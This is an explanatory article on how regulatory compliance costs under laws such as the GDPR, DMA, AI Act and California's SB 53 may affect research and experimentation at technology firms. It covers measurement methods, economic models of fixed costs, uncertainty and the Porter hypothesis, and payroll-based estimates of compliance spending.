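# Regulatory compliance costs at technology firms and their effect on research and experimentation

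## What compliance burden means and how its effect on research is measured

Compliance cost is the money and staff time a firm spends, and the delay it accepts, to meet a rule and prove that it has done so. Technology firms bear these costs under laws on privacy, competition, consumer protection and, more recently, artificial intelligence. Economists and politicians disagree about whether the costs reduce research and development, which is spending meant to create new knowledge, products or processes. They also disagree about whether the costs reduce experimentation, which means trying out ideas, products or business models when nobody knows how they will turn out.

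Four laws come up most often in the debate. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the European Union adopted in 2016 and has applied since May 2018, limits how organisations collect, combine, store and use personal data. The EU's Digital Markets Act (DMA) of 2022 covers only the largest platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. It restricts practices such as ranking their own services above rivals' and requires them to open some functions to competing products. The EU's AI Act of 2024 sets duties according to risk. Among applications, the heaviest duties fall on high-risk systems, such as AI used in hiring or medical care. The Act's duties start in stages, on a timetable that the EU amended in 2026. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires developers of the most powerful AI models to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious safety incidents to the state.

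### The claim and the counter-claim

The best-known argument that rules hold back innovation comes from *The future of European competitiveness* (Draghi, 2024), a report that the former president of the European Central Bank wrote at the European Commission's request. It lists around 100 technology-focused EU laws and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks across the member states. Many of the laws prescribe business practices in advance to prevent possible harms. National authorities add their own requirements, so a firm that sells in several countries faces several versions of the same rule. Limits on storing and processing data raise costs further and make it harder to build large data sets for training AI. The report concludes that only larger companies, often from outside the EU, can afford to comply, and that some young firms may choose not to operate in Europe at all.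 In a speech a year later, published in the Groupe d'études géopolitiques' *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), Draghi added that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20% for European firms compared with American ones.

AI and platform companies make the same case against particular laws. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) reported that OpenAI asked the US government to override state AI laws that risk "bogging down innovation". In the same consultation, Google complained of a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules, according to TechTarget. In June 2026, Apple announced in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026) that, because of the DMA, its new voice assistant would not reach European iPhones and iPads with that year's software release.

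The strongest argument that compliance reduces research is that the engineers who understand a product well enough to document it for a regulator are often the people who would build the next one, and a firm cannot quickly hire more of them. The argument adds that where products become outdated within months, a six-month delay can lose a market. The largest loss may not appear in any accounts, because nobody records the products a firm never started.

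Draghi's own evidence on research spending is weaker than this. He blames European companies' low research spending mainly on an industrial structure in which car makers have remained the biggest spenders for two decades. He brings in regulation later, as an obstacle to young firms trying to grow. He also concedes that the EU has no common method for assessing the regulatory burden. The Commission applies its formula, the Standard Cost Model, unevenly, and the Parliament and the Council have no method for costing their amendments to draft laws.

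The legal scholar Bradford (2024), in *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, argues that strict rules do not necessarily lead to weak innovation. She attributes Europe's lag behind the United States mainly to a fragmented market, underdeveloped capital markets, punitive bankruptcy law and a failure to attract foreign talent. She accepts that compliance can divert resources from research and that the GDPR has imposed costs, especially on small technology companies. But she argues that rules can also steer firms towards new products and produce benefits, such as privacy, that firms cannot sell and that therefore do not appear in their revenue.

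Draghi and Bradford agree on a good deal. Draghi also blames market fragmentation and weak finance, and Bradford accepts that compliance has costs. They disagree about whether the effect of the rules, net of any gains, is large enough to matter beside the other causes. A list of laws or of successful American companies cannot settle that. In *Designing Innovation-Friendly Regulation*, Meyers and de Streel (2026) take a position between the two. They argue that rules aimed at genuine market failures can increase innovation, and that badly designed ones divert resources into compliance and discourage experimentation. They wrote the paper for a research centre whose supporters on the project included Amazon, Microsoft and several public regulators.

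### Four parts of the burden

Compliance burden covers direct spending, staff diverted from other work, delay and uncertainty. Each affects research in a different way, so a study that measures only one can easily miss the rest.

Direct spending is the part of the compliance burden that a firm is billed for. The firm pays a lawyer €8,000 to draft contracts that cover patients' data. If its revenue is €1 million a year, the fee is 0.8% of revenue, compared with 0.008% for a competitor with revenue of €100 million that needs the same contracts. Economists call a cost that does not grow with the size of the firm a fixed cost, and such costs are why this debate focuses so much on small firms. Large totals can mislead because they may be small relative to revenue. Bradford cites a report that the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had spent about $7.8 billion on GDPR compliance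 by May 2018. That is about $16 million each, well under one percent of revenue for companies of that size.

Firms receive no invoice for staff time diverted to compliance. An engineer who was about to rebuild a product's calendar might instead spend three weeks tracing where the company's databases store patients' phone numbers. Google said its own work on the GDPR took "hundreds of years of human time", but that figure means little without knowing how many of its thousands of engineers did the work and what they would have done otherwise. Diverted time is the part of the compliance burden most closely tied to research, since research at a software firm consists largely of engineers' time. It is also easy to miss in the accounts, because recorded research spending doesn't change if the engineer's salary is still listed under research and development.

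Compliance can also delay a release. The firm finishes a text-message reminder in March but releases it in June because a data-protection review comes first. It may pay almost nothing extra, but it loses three months of sales and of learning how customers use the feature. Outsiders can often see a delay by comparing release dates between countries, but its cause is harder to see. In one case, Apple and the Commission agree about the date but dispute the cause. Apple said it was withholding its assistant because of the DMA. A Commission spokesperson replied that Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met EU privacy and security standards, in a statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*.

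Regulatory uncertainty means not knowing what a rule will require, when it will apply or how regulators will enforce it. Suppose the dental-software firm considers training a model to predict which patients will miss appointments, but drops the idea because it cannot tell whether the AI Act would treat the model as high-risk. Uncertainty can deter projects like this before a law takes effect, and it can deter firms that the law turns out not to cover. Overlapping laws add to the uncertainty. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025), summarising Draghi's concerns, points to unclear overlaps between the GDPR and the AI Act.

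Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen (2026), in *Regulatory uncertainty is what actually holds back innovation*, consider this last part the most damaging. When a firm cannot recover its money from a failed project, it makes sense to wait for the rules to settle, and they find this result more consistent across studies than any effect of regulation itself. Much of their evidence comes from medical devices, nanomedicine and monetary policy, so applying it to AI rules is an inference. The argument is also awkward for opponents of regulation, because attempts to remove rules create uncertainty too. The paper's example is President Trump's executive order against "burdensome" state AI laws, which leaves firms unsure which of those laws will survive.

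One part of the compliance burden can also rise while another falls. Detailed guidance from a regulator may give the dental-software firm more forms to fill in, but also make the rules clear enough that the firm builds the prediction model.

### What researchers count

Researchers cannot observe innovation directly, so they measure something they can count. They usually start with research spending because companies and statistical offices already record it. Spending measures effort but not whether the effort produced anything. It can also rise because of a rule. *Regulation and Innovation*, a 2025 evidence review by Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah for the British agency Innovate UK, describes "compliance innovation" as new products, services or processes that firms develop specifically to meet a requirement. A new method of encrypting dental records would be an example, and its cost would normally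 count as research spending.

Patents measure research results more directly, but they can appear years after the work. Patenting also varies widely between industries, and many software firms rely on secrecy or speed instead. Venture funding, money that specialised investors put into young companies, reacts much faster. But it reflects what investors expect, and it changes with interest rates even when the rules stay the same. It also has little to do with research inside established firms.

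Product launches are easy to count, but the count doesn't show how new or important each product is. Bradford raises this objection to a study of apps that left Google's store after the GDPR, arguing that some of the missing apps were probably copies of others, so innovation may have fallen less than the number of apps. The number of tests a firm runs comes closest to measuring experimentation in the everyday sense. Online firms run A/B tests, showing two versions of a page to randomly chosen users and comparing the results. But companies seldom publish how many they run, and a thousand tests of button colours may teach a firm less than one test of a new service.

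A single rule can easily move these outcomes in different directions. Suppose a privacy law requires the dental-software firm to get patients' consent before it analyses their behaviour. Fewer patients take part, so the firm runs fewer tests and releases fewer features. It hires a specialist to build the encryption system, which raises its research spending, and it patents the result. Investors read about the law and put less money into the firm's younger rivals. Even if both did their calculations correctly, a researcher looking at patents could report that the law had stimulated innovation, while another looking at venture funding could report that it had reduced innovation.

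A count of new products would also miss a change in the type of innovation. Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that some firms moved under the GDPR from radical innovation (products new to the market) to incremental innovation (improvements to existing ones). Researchers can survey firms about this shift, but response rates are often low and firms misjudge their own record. In studies of start-ups, researchers can observe only the firms that survive. If a rule forces the weakest firms to close, average research spending among the rest may rise.

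### Comparing with what would have happened

Even with a good measure, a researcher needs to know how much research would have taken place without the rule. Nobody can observe this counterfactual, because the same firm cannot both face a rule and not face it in the same year. The reliability of every method therefore depends on what it uses in place of the counterfactual.

The most common method is difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group covered by a rule with the change over the same period in a group that isn't. The numbers below are invented.

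| Average research spending per firm (thousand euros) | Before the rule | After the rule | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the rule | 100 | 110 | +10 |
| Country without the rule | 80 | 100 | +20 |
| Difference-in-differences | | | −10 |

Research spending rose by 10 in the country with the rule, from 100 to 110, and by 20 in the other country, from 80 to 100. If spending in the first country would also have risen by 20 without the rule, its firms would have reached 120, and the estimated effect of the rule is (110 − 100) − (100 − 80) = −10. A reader who looked only at the first country, or compared the two countries only after the rule, might instead conclude that the rule helped, because spending rose in the first country and ended higher there than in the other.

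This estimate assumes that spending in the two countries would have changed by the same amount without the rule, which economists call the parallel-trends assumption. They usually check whether the two groups followed similar trends in the years before the rule. Similar trends make the assumption more believable but don't prove it. The estimate also depends on whether changes are compared in absolute amounts or percentages. Spending in the second country grew by 25%. If spending in the first country had grown by the same percentage, it would have reached 125, and the estimated loss would be 15.

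The comparison can also mislead if firms act before the rule applies, or if the rule affects the group it doesn't cover. The EU adopted the GDPR two years before applying it, so some of the "before" figures already reflect firms' preparations. If engineers leave the country with the rule for jobs in the country without it, research falls in the first and rises in the second, so the comparison overstates the first country's loss.

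When a rule covers a single country and no other country resembles it closely enough, researchers can use synthetic control, which compares it with a weighted mix of unaffected countries or firms. The weights add up to one and are chosen so that the mix follows the covered country as closely as possible before the rule. Suppose the covered country spent 100, and two others spent 80 and 130. A mix of 60% of the first and 40% of the second also gives 100. If those two countries later spend 100 and 140, the mix rises to 116, and if the covered country then spends 110, the estimated effect is −6. A real study would match many years, because many bad mixes fit a single year by chance. It would also repeat the exercise for countries that had no such rule, to see how often a gap of that size appears by chance. The method works poorly for extreme cases such as the United States in software, which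 no mix of other countries closely resembles.

Both methods need a comparison group that the rule doesn't affect, which is hard to find when a law covers every firm at once. The GDPR began to apply on the same day to firms across the EU and to foreign firms that serve people there. Researchers can compare firms that have many European customers with firms that have few, but this measures only the difference in the law's effect between the two groups. If the law cut research by 5 units at every firm and by a further 3 at the most exposed ones, the comparison would show a loss of 3 and miss the 5 common to all firms. Comparing years instead mixes the law's effect with those of other events, such as the 2020 pandemic or the 2022 rise in interest rates, which reduced venture funding everywhere.

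The effect of AI laws is also hard to measure. SB 53 places its heaviest duties on developers that train the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Only a handful of companies worldwide meet both conditions, and the firms just below the threshold are in a different business, so they make a poor comparison.

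## What economic theory predicts

Research can fall after a new law for several reasons. Economic theory helps to tell them apart, because each leaves a different pattern in the data. It also covers cases in which a rule increases innovation or slower research is worthwhile.

### A bill that does not grow with the firm

In a hypothetical example, a rule costs every firm €100,000 a year, whatever its size. A software company with 10 employees might spend €400,000 a year on research, mostly on the salaries of four engineers. Compliance would cost it the equivalent of 25% of that budget, or about one engineer's salary. A company with 1,000 employees and the same mix of staff would spend €40 million on research, and the same compliance cost would equal 0.25% of that budget.

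A firm chooses a research project by comparing its expected cost and earnings. The €100,000 compliance bill is due whether or not the project goes ahead, so it changes neither number. The small firm therefore need not cut its research by a quarter. If it has savings or willing lenders, it would keep the project and pay the bill out of profits, through lower dividends or less pay for the owners. For the same reason, a profitable company can face a very large compliance bill without cutting its research.

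This reasoning fails when a firm cannot raise money. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah point out that lenders and investors are wary of innovative projects because nobody knows whether the product will work or anyone will want it. A young firm without profits has limited cash, so it has to cut other spending to pay for compliance. Research is easy to cut because it earns nothing this year, whereas cutting customer support would lose sales at once. The reasoning also fails if compliance takes up engineers' time and the firm cannot hire replacements.

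Compliance costs matter most to people who have not yet started a firm. An established company has already paid to build its product, so it will keep operating as long as it makes some profit after compliance costs. A founder has yet to pay for development, and an extra €100,000 a year may make the plan unprofitable. Meyers and de Streel criticise the European Commission's efforts to cut red tape on similar grounds, arguing that these efforts have focused more on costs that existing businesses already bear than on what firms might do if the rules did not prevent it.

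Some rules apply only to firms with at least a certain number of employees, so a firm can avoid them by staying small. The economists Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen model these rules as a tax on growth.

### A charge on every experiment

Other compliance costs recur with each new product or test. For instance, a firm may need a separate privacy assessment for every trial. Firms weigh these costs when deciding on each project, so even a rich firm has a reason to run fewer projects.

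If a firm has a budget B, each test costs c, and compliance adds k per test, the firm can run B/(c + k) tests, rounded down. Without compliance costs, a firm with a budget of €1,000,000 can run 100 tests at €10,000 each. If compliance adds €5,000 per test, each test costs €15,000 and the firm can afford 66.

How much the missing 34 tests matter depends on how the value of ideas varies. In a normal distribution, most results lie near the average and very large ones almost never occur. In a Pareto distribution, very large results are rare but not negligible. With an exponent of 1.5, doubling the size of a result makes it about 2.8 times as rare, whatever the starting size. The table is an illustration and does not estimate the effect of any real law.

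| Distribution of results | Expected best of 100 tests | Expected best of 66 tests | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, with an average of zero | 2.51 standard deviations | 2.36 standard deviations | 6% |
| Pareto, exponent 1.5 | 58 times the smallest possible result | 44 times the smallest possible result | 24% |

The best result is the right measure if a firm can use only one of its ideas, as with pricing schemes. If it can adopt every idea that works, its expected total gain falls by 34% under both distributions, because the 34 tests it loses are of average quality. The loss is smaller if the firm can identify weak ideas beforehand and drops those.

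A fixed charge per test reduces the number of cheap tests proportionally more than the number of expensive ones. For a firm with a testing budget of €1 million, a €5,000 charge would reduce the number of tests from 200 to 100 if each test costs €5,000, but only from 10 to 9 if each costs €100,000.

Real data suggest that the Pareto case matters in practice. *A/B Testing with Fat Tails* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2020) found that the best way for a company to divide a limited number of users among tests of new ideas depends on whether most of the gains come from typical ideas or from rare, large successes. An early draft, *A/B Testing* (Azevedo, Deng and colleagues, 2018), put the dividing line at a tail exponent of 3. Above 3, a company should pick a few promising ideas and test each on many users. Below 3, it should test every idea, because even a small test will reveal the ones that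 matter most.

The draft used nearly 1,500 tests from Microsoft's search engine Bing, with an average of about 20 million users each. The estimated exponent for the main measure, the share of searches in which users found what they wanted, was 1.15, which makes large successes even more important than in the table. According to a later draft, quoted in the marketing newsletter post *The inequality of A/B testing*, the best 2% of ideas produced 74.8% of Bing's past gains. Bing's engineers were also poor at guessing which ideas those would be, so they could not have avoided the loss by dropping only weak ones.

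In the 2018 draft, Azevedo and colleagues calculated that running 20% more tests with the same total number of users would raise Bing's expected profit by about 18%. They also found that a test on 1 to 5 million users would capture much of the value of a test on 20 million. If so, a privacy law that leaves fewer users in each test would harm such a company less than one that requires separate paperwork for each test.

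Bing, however, is a poor example of a firm that a compliance charge would stop from testing, because it is short of users rather than money. According to the later draft, extra tests would be worthwhile even if each had fixed costs of hundreds of thousands of dollars a year, so €5,000 would make little difference. The formula B/(c + k) fits a start-up with a fixed budget much better, but Azevedo and colleagues warn against applying their estimates to smaller or newer products. Even at Bing, two measures of long-run use had exponents of about 4, which favours a few large tests. The best evidence that firms lose out by running fewer tests therefore comes from a firm that could easily afford to run more.

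### Waiting for the rules to settle

A firm that can invest now or later has what economists call a real option. The option to wait has value, and the firm gives it up once it spends money it cannot recover.

The dental-software firm from the previous section can build its model for predicting missed appointments for €100,000. It expects to earn €150,000 from the model before compliance costs, and waiting a year would reduce any profit by 10%. Under a strict but settled rule, compliance costs €40,000. Under an unclear rule, compliance will cost either nothing or €60,000, with equal probability, and the firm will find out which in a year.

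| Expected profit | Build now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| Settled rule, compliance costs €40,000 | €10,000 | €9,000 |
| Unclear rule, compliance costs €0 or €60,000 | €20,000 | €22,500 |

Under the strict but settled rule, the firm builds at once because it would learn nothing by waiting. Under the unclear rule, building now brings either a profit of €50,000 or a loss of €10,000, which are equally likely and average to a profit of €20,000. If the firm waits, it can build only in the good case, for an average profit of €25,000, which the delay reduces to €22,500. The firm therefore waits, even though the unclear rule costs less on average and building now would be more profitable than under the strict rule.

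The result assumes that the firm cannot recover its investment, expects the uncertainty to end, and would lose little profit by waiting. If a year's delay cost more than 20% of the profit, for instance because a rival would release the same feature, the firm would build now. The theory predicts more waiting for slow, expensive projects than for quick ones. It does not predict that every AI company will wait, because many AI products become outdated quickly.

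Vinals Musquera and Babwah Brennen report that firms sometimes scale back long-term investment when policy is hard to predict, even where the current burden is light. They add that large companies are probably better able to change course. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, cites Galasso and Luo's finding that patenting on medical implants fell by 35% after a potential extension of product-liability law. Those firms faced the prospect of a stricter law as well as uncertainty about it, so the drop can't be attributed entirely to uncertainty.

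Postponing a burdensome rule can give companies a reason to delay preparing for it. The EU delayed parts of the AI Act because industry standards were not ready, and Meyers and de Streel worry that companies will now work slowly on standards in the hope of further delays. They also note that the mere threat of regulation can prompt firms to innovate, provided they are fairly certain what the policy will be.

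### How a rule could increase innovation

In 1991 the business scholar Michael Porter argued that strict environmental rules could encourage innovation. Meyers and de Streel describe three versions of this idea, known as the Porter hypothesis. In the narrow version, rules change the direction of innovation without necessarily increasing the amount. In the weak version, they prompt some innovation that would not otherwise have happened. In the strong version, the innovation makes firms more productive, and its benefits can exceed the cost of complying.

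Suppose the dental-software firm spends €15,000 of its engineers' time tracing where it keeps patients' phone numbers. The engineers find that the firm is paying to store the same records in three databases. Deleting two of them saves €5,000 a year, so the work pays for itself in three years. One objection is that the firm could have made this saving without a law. Porter answered that outside pressure can overcome inertia inside companies. This is plausible when a saving is easy to overlook, as it is here, but less so when it is large and obvious.

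Meyers and de Streel consider the evidence for the narrow and weak versions reasonable. Some meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies, support the strong version, but other reviewers find the evidence inconclusive. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025), a law article that argues for stronger AI rules, cites a 2017 review by Dechezleprêtre and Sato, who concluded that environmental rules can induce cleaner technology and generally have small effects on competitiveness. Such small effects are evidence against both serious damage and the large gains that the strong version predicts.

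Studies of green technology have another weakness. Abdul-Rahman and Nafizah report that environmental rules have a moderate positive effect on green innovation. But if a company moves ten engineers from engine design to emissions filters, its green patents may rise while its total output of new ideas stays the same, which would support only the narrow version.

Almost all of these tests concern pollution, and Meyers and de Streel found very little research on whether the hypothesis holds for digital rules. They doubt that it carries over easily. A regulator can measure carbon emissions and adjust a tax until firms respond. Privacy, competition and security have no common unit and sometimes conflict, so a regulator cannot easily tell whether a rule is too strict. Digital innovation also often comes from unexpected firms, as ChatGPT did from OpenAI, so regulators don't know to consult those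 firms when writing the rules.

This literature suggests several conditions under which rules are likely to help. There must be a market failure to correct, because firms already have a reason to make profitable changes. In the early 1990s, for example, the EU required mobile networks to use a single standard, GSM. Nokia and Ericsson could then build for the whole European market, while American companies backed competing systems. Firms also need something better to switch to. Carbon prices encouraged innovation because renewable energy and electrification were becoming practical. Without these alternatives, the prices would have worked mainly as a tax.

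Tests of the Porter hypothesis often find an inverted U, with innovation highest under moderately strict rules. A lax rule brings paperwork without giving firms a reason to change, and a very strict one drives them out of the market. Deadlines involve a similar trade-off. Firms given too little time take people off research to comply, but those given too much may spend it lobbying for repeal. Meyers and de Streel also favour rules that set a goal and let firms choose how to reach it, because a required method can soon become obsolete.

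These conditions are sensible, but they make the hypothesis hard to disprove. If a rule fails, defenders of the hypothesis can always reply that lawmakers designed the rule badly. To test the hypothesis fairly, researchers would have to judge a rule's design before they know its outcome.

### When slower adoption is worth the cost

All of these arguments treat lost innovation as harmful. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, ask when society should deliberately adopt a promising technology slowly. In their model, each sector of the economy can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have very harmful uses, which they call a disaster. After a disaster, some of the sectors that have switched cannot switch back. Nobody knows whether a disaster will happen, but the longer society goes without one,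 the less likely it becomes.

A sector should switch when

αN − O > μλη × [O/(ρ − g_O) + (δ − α)N/(ρ − g_N)]

The left side is the extra output from switching today. O is the quality of the old technology, N is the quality of the new one, and α measures how well the new one suits the sector. On the right, μ is the current probability that a disaster will ever happen, λ is the rate at which it would arrive, and η is the chance that the sector could not switch back. The square brackets hold the total loss from being stuck, which is the output the old technology would have produced plus the amount by which the damage, δN, exceeds the new technology's output. The discount rate ρ gives less weight to later years, and g_O and g_N are the rates at which the two technologies improve.

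If damages are large, faster improvement in the new technology calls for slower adoption, at least after an initial period. Faster improvement moves g_N closer to ρ, which shrinks the last denominator in the formula and increases the loss from being stuck. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, the chance of a disaster starts at 20%, half of the sectors cannot switch back, and damages range from one to five times a sector's output. The best path to full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology improves by 2.6% a year, and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8%. When damages are smaller than the output from the new technology, faster improvement instead calls for faster adoption.

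In this model, private firms would adopt the technology too quickly because they bear only part of the damage. A separate tax for each sector could correct that, but a regulator would need to know a great deal about each sector. Acemoglu and Lensman also consider a policy that lets low-risk sectors adopt freely and bans the technology in high-risk sectors until a set date. They call this a regulatory sandbox, though the term usually means supervised testing with real customers. They see their results as supporting the AI Act's approach of setting duties according to how the technology is used.

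The model omits an effect that is important to the debate about research. In the model, the new technology improves at the same rate no matter how few sectors use it. In reality, sales fund research and customers find faults, so slower adoption would probably slow progress too.

Gans objects to a related assumption, that society learns about harm simply by letting time pass. He calls this "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harms only by using the technology. His model has two periods, and wider use in the first makes it more likely that any harm is discovered before the second.

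Being able to learn from a technology's use and then withdraw it can change whether a government should adopt it. Suppose a technology brings a benefit of 1 per period if it is safe and a net loss of 2 if it is harmful, with a 35% chance that it is harmful. Using it for one period has an expected value of 0.65 − 0.70 = −0.05, so a cautious government would refuse. But if full use in the first period reveals whether the technology is safe, and the government can withdraw it if it isn't, the second period has an expected value of 0.65. The total is 0.60, so the government should adopt the technology everywhere immediately.

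If the government cannot withdraw the technology, full adoption is worth −0.05 in each period, or −0.10 in total. Adopting it in half the economy is worth +0.10, because the other half can still avoid it if harm appears. Gans also finds, in general terms, that when adoption is irreversible, learning by doing makes an optimistic government more cautious, while a pessimistic one may allow some use in order to learn.

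Acemoglu and Lensman accept that early use may help society learn, and suggest future work on adoption in a few sectors. They therefore disagree with Gans mainly about the facts of how people discover harms and whether they can undo them. Both papers use schools as an example. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest that it may be impossible to remove language models from secondary education even after it is clear that they harm learning. Gans argues that a trial might show students losing motivation but miss the benefits of personal tuition that appear later. Both could be right, and if so, it would be sensible to start with a few schools.

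### What one should observe

| Explanation | What should happen | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cost | Small firms short of cash cut research and fewer firms start; large, profitable firms barely change | Research falls by the same percentage at large and small firms |
| Charge per test | Firms run fewer tests, and cheap tests decline most | The number of tests holds steady although each costs more |
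| Waiting | Investment falls while the rule is unclear and recovers once regulators settle it | Investment stays low after clear guidance |
| Porter hypothesis, weak version | Innovation rises in the regulated area without an equal fall elsewhere | Firms only move staff from one kind of project to another |
| Porter hypothesis, strong version | Regulated firms become more productive than similar unregulated ones | Savings never cover the cost of complying |
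| Acemoglu and Lensman | Delay prevents harms that nobody could later undo | People discover the harms only through use, or can easily reverse them |
| Gans | Early use reveals harms that tests missed, in time to act on them | Tests find the harms first, or use reveals them too late |

The number of new firms could fall after a law passes either because of fixed compliance costs or because firms are waiting to learn what the law means. The timing of the fall helps to distinguish these explanations. If firms are waiting, the fall should begin when lawmakers start to debate the law and end when its meaning becomes clear. If fixed costs are the cause, the fall should last as long as the law does. Researchers who stop collecting data a year after a law takes effect can't distinguish postponed projects from abandoned ones.

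Settling Gans's dispute with Acemoglu and Lensman would take records of past harms that show whether tests or users revealed each one and whether anyone managed to reverse it. Data on research spending cannot settle the dispute, because spending could fall whichever side is right.

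## How much compliance costs: payroll measures and official forecasts

The arguments about fixed costs and diverted engineers depend on how much firms spend on compliance and which firms spend the most. Few companies record this spending separately, so economists estimate it from payrolls. For rules that have not taken effect, officials forecast the cost by multiplying the hours a typical firm will need by an hourly wage and by the number of firms. Both kinds of estimate depend heavily on which work counts as compliance.

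### Adding up the regulatory part of each job

The payroll method uses O*NET, a US Department of Labor database that lists about 20 tasks for each occupation and rates how important each task is to the job. Researchers first mark the tasks that involve regulation, such as a restaurant manager's task of monitoring compliance with health and fire rules. They then score each occupation by the share of its tasks that involve regulation, weighted by importance. Finally, they multiply each occupation's score by what a firm pays people in that occupation, add up the results and divide by the firm's total wage bill.

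Suppose the dental-software firm employs eight people. Its operations manager has five tasks, with importance ratings of 5, 4, 4, 4 and 3, which add up to 20. Only the last task, keeping the firm's data-protection records, is regulatory, so the manager's score is 3/20, or 0.15. The job descriptions of the engineers and support staff contain no regulatory tasks.

| Occupation | Staff | Total pay | Score | Pay counted as compliance |
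|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engineers | 4 | €320,000 | 0 | €0 |
| Support staff | 3 | €120,000 | 0 | €0 |
| Operations manager | 1 | €60,000 | 0.15 | €9,000 |
| Total | 8 | €500,000 | | €9,000 |

Compliance accounts for €9,000 of the €500,000 wage bill, or 1.8%. This total leaves out the three weeks an engineer spent tracing patients' phone numbers, because the score reflects what engineers do in general. Those weeks cost about €4,600 in salary and would raise the share to 2.7%. The method is therefore weakest at measuring engineering time diverted to compliance.

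Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023), in *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, applied the method to a government survey of about 1.2 million American workplaces from 2002 to 2014. They searched 19,636 task descriptions for words such as "regulation", "statute" and "license". After removing false matches by hand, such as "code" meaning computer code, they had 829 regulatory tasks. Their cautious estimate gives a task less weight if its link to government rules is unclear or if regulation is only one of several things in the description. By this estimate, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. Their broad estimate counts every matched task in full and includes tax work, which raises the average to 3.33%.

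Firms varied widely around the averages. On the cautious measure, half of firms spent less than 0.9% of their wages on compliance, while about one in 200 spent more than 10%. National compliance spending in 2014 was $79 billion on the cautious measure and $239 billion on the broad one, or $289 billion including equipment. After inflation, the total grew by about 1% a year from 2002 to 2014, roughly half as fast as the economy.

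The measure responds to changes in the law. After Congress restricted credit card fees in 2009, the share rose sharply at card issuers and stayed flat at similar lenders. In oil and gas extraction, it fell after a 2005 law exempted the industry from some environmental rules, and rose again after the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill led to stricter rules. An older measure, which counts restrictive words in federal regulations, rose after the 2005 law because writing the exemption added such words.

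Trebbi and colleagues also looked at 14 million job advertisements, which give some idea of what the scores miss. Even in occupations with a score of zero, roughly 1% of the skills employers asked for concerned regulation.

### Medium-sized firms and the highest share

The share of wages that firms spend on compliance rises with size up to about 500 employees and then falls. At firms of about that size, the share is 47% greater than at the smallest firms and 18% greater than at the largest. The pattern is clear in finance, retail and other services, and weaker in manufacturing and utilities.

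Trebbi and colleagues attribute the rise to exemptions. Many American rules require less of small firms, so a company takes on new duties as it grows. They attribute the fall above 500 employees to fixed costs, since large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists. They found no evidence that differences in enforcement between small and large firms mattered much.

This pattern is evidence against the view that small firms always bear the most, but it does not refute the argument about fixed costs. Fixed costs would produce the fall above 500 employees, and the rise below 500 suggests that lawmakers can offset those costs with exemptions. A rule without exemptions could still weigh most on the smallest firms.

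The study may also understate what small firms pay, because it excludes fees for outside lawyers and accountants. In surveys by trade associations, outside advisers accounted for 2.8% of compliance costs in finance and 8.7% in manufacturing. Those are industry averages, and a firm with eight employees is more likely to need an outside lawyer than one with its own legal department. The study also covers only existing firms, so it cannot show how many founders gave up before they hired anyone. Nor does it separately measure the one-time cost of learning the rules and setting up a compliance system.

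### Europe and a higher American figure

*Regulatory compliance costs and productivity* (Andrews, Turban and Tyros, 2026) extended the method to other countries for the OECD. It estimates that compliance work accounted for 4.0% of American wages in 2012 and 4.2% in 2024. *Time for a regulatory reset?* (Andrews, Duran-Franch and Turban) puts the 2024 figure at about $521 billion, or 1.8% of GDP. European surveys have less detail on pay, so for Europe the researchers measured compliance work's share of employment, which rose from 3.7% in 2011 to 3.9% in 2023.

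The American figure of 4.2% is a share of wages, while the European figure of 3.9% is a share of employment, so the two cannot be used to compare the burden of compliance. Regulatory occupations made up 3.2% of American employment in 2023, well below the European share. Their share of American wages is higher because people in these occupations earn more than average.

Another weakness of the European number is that it relies on American task descriptions, because European statistics describe jobs in less detail than O*NET does. The gap between 3.2% and 3.9% therefore means that more Europeans work in the kinds of job that involve regulation in the United States. If the GDPR makes a German engineer spend more time on privacy than an American engineer with the same job title, the measure misses the difference.

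Estimates of compliance costs for the United States also vary a great deal with the definition. Simkovic and Zhang's *Measuring Regulation* (2019), which used an early version of the method, counted only occupations in which regulatory tasks made up more than a fifth of the work, such as lawyers and compliance officers. *Regulatory Intensity and Firm-Specific Exposure* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) instead uses federal agencies' own estimates of how long the public spends on their paperwork. *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* (2023), a summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research, gives the broad Trebbi measure for the whole economy.

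| Estimate for the United States | What counts as compliance | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Simkovic and Zhang | Regulatory tasks in heavily regulatory occupations only | 0.3% of wages, 2016 |
| Trebbi and colleagues, cautious | Regulatory tasks in all occupations, with less weight for doubtful ones | 1.6% of wages, 2014 |
| NBER, on the broad Trebbi measure | All regulatory tasks in full, plus tax | 3.8% of wages, 2014 |
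| Andrews and colleagues | Regulatory tasks in all occupations, as scored for the OECD | 4.0% of wages, 2012 |
| Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance | Time spent on federal paperwork | 3.2% of working hours, average for 1980–2020 |

Much of the gap between the headline American figures, 3.3% from Trebbi and colleagues and 4.0% from the OECD, comes from weighting. The 3.3% is an average across firms, so a five-person firm counts as much as a bank. Weighting firms by their wage bills raises the broad Trebbi measure to about 3.8%. Trebbi and colleagues also leave out government, law firms and accountants. The OECD probably includes at least some of them, given that its 2023 figure for the District of Columbia, the seat of the federal government, was 7.5%.

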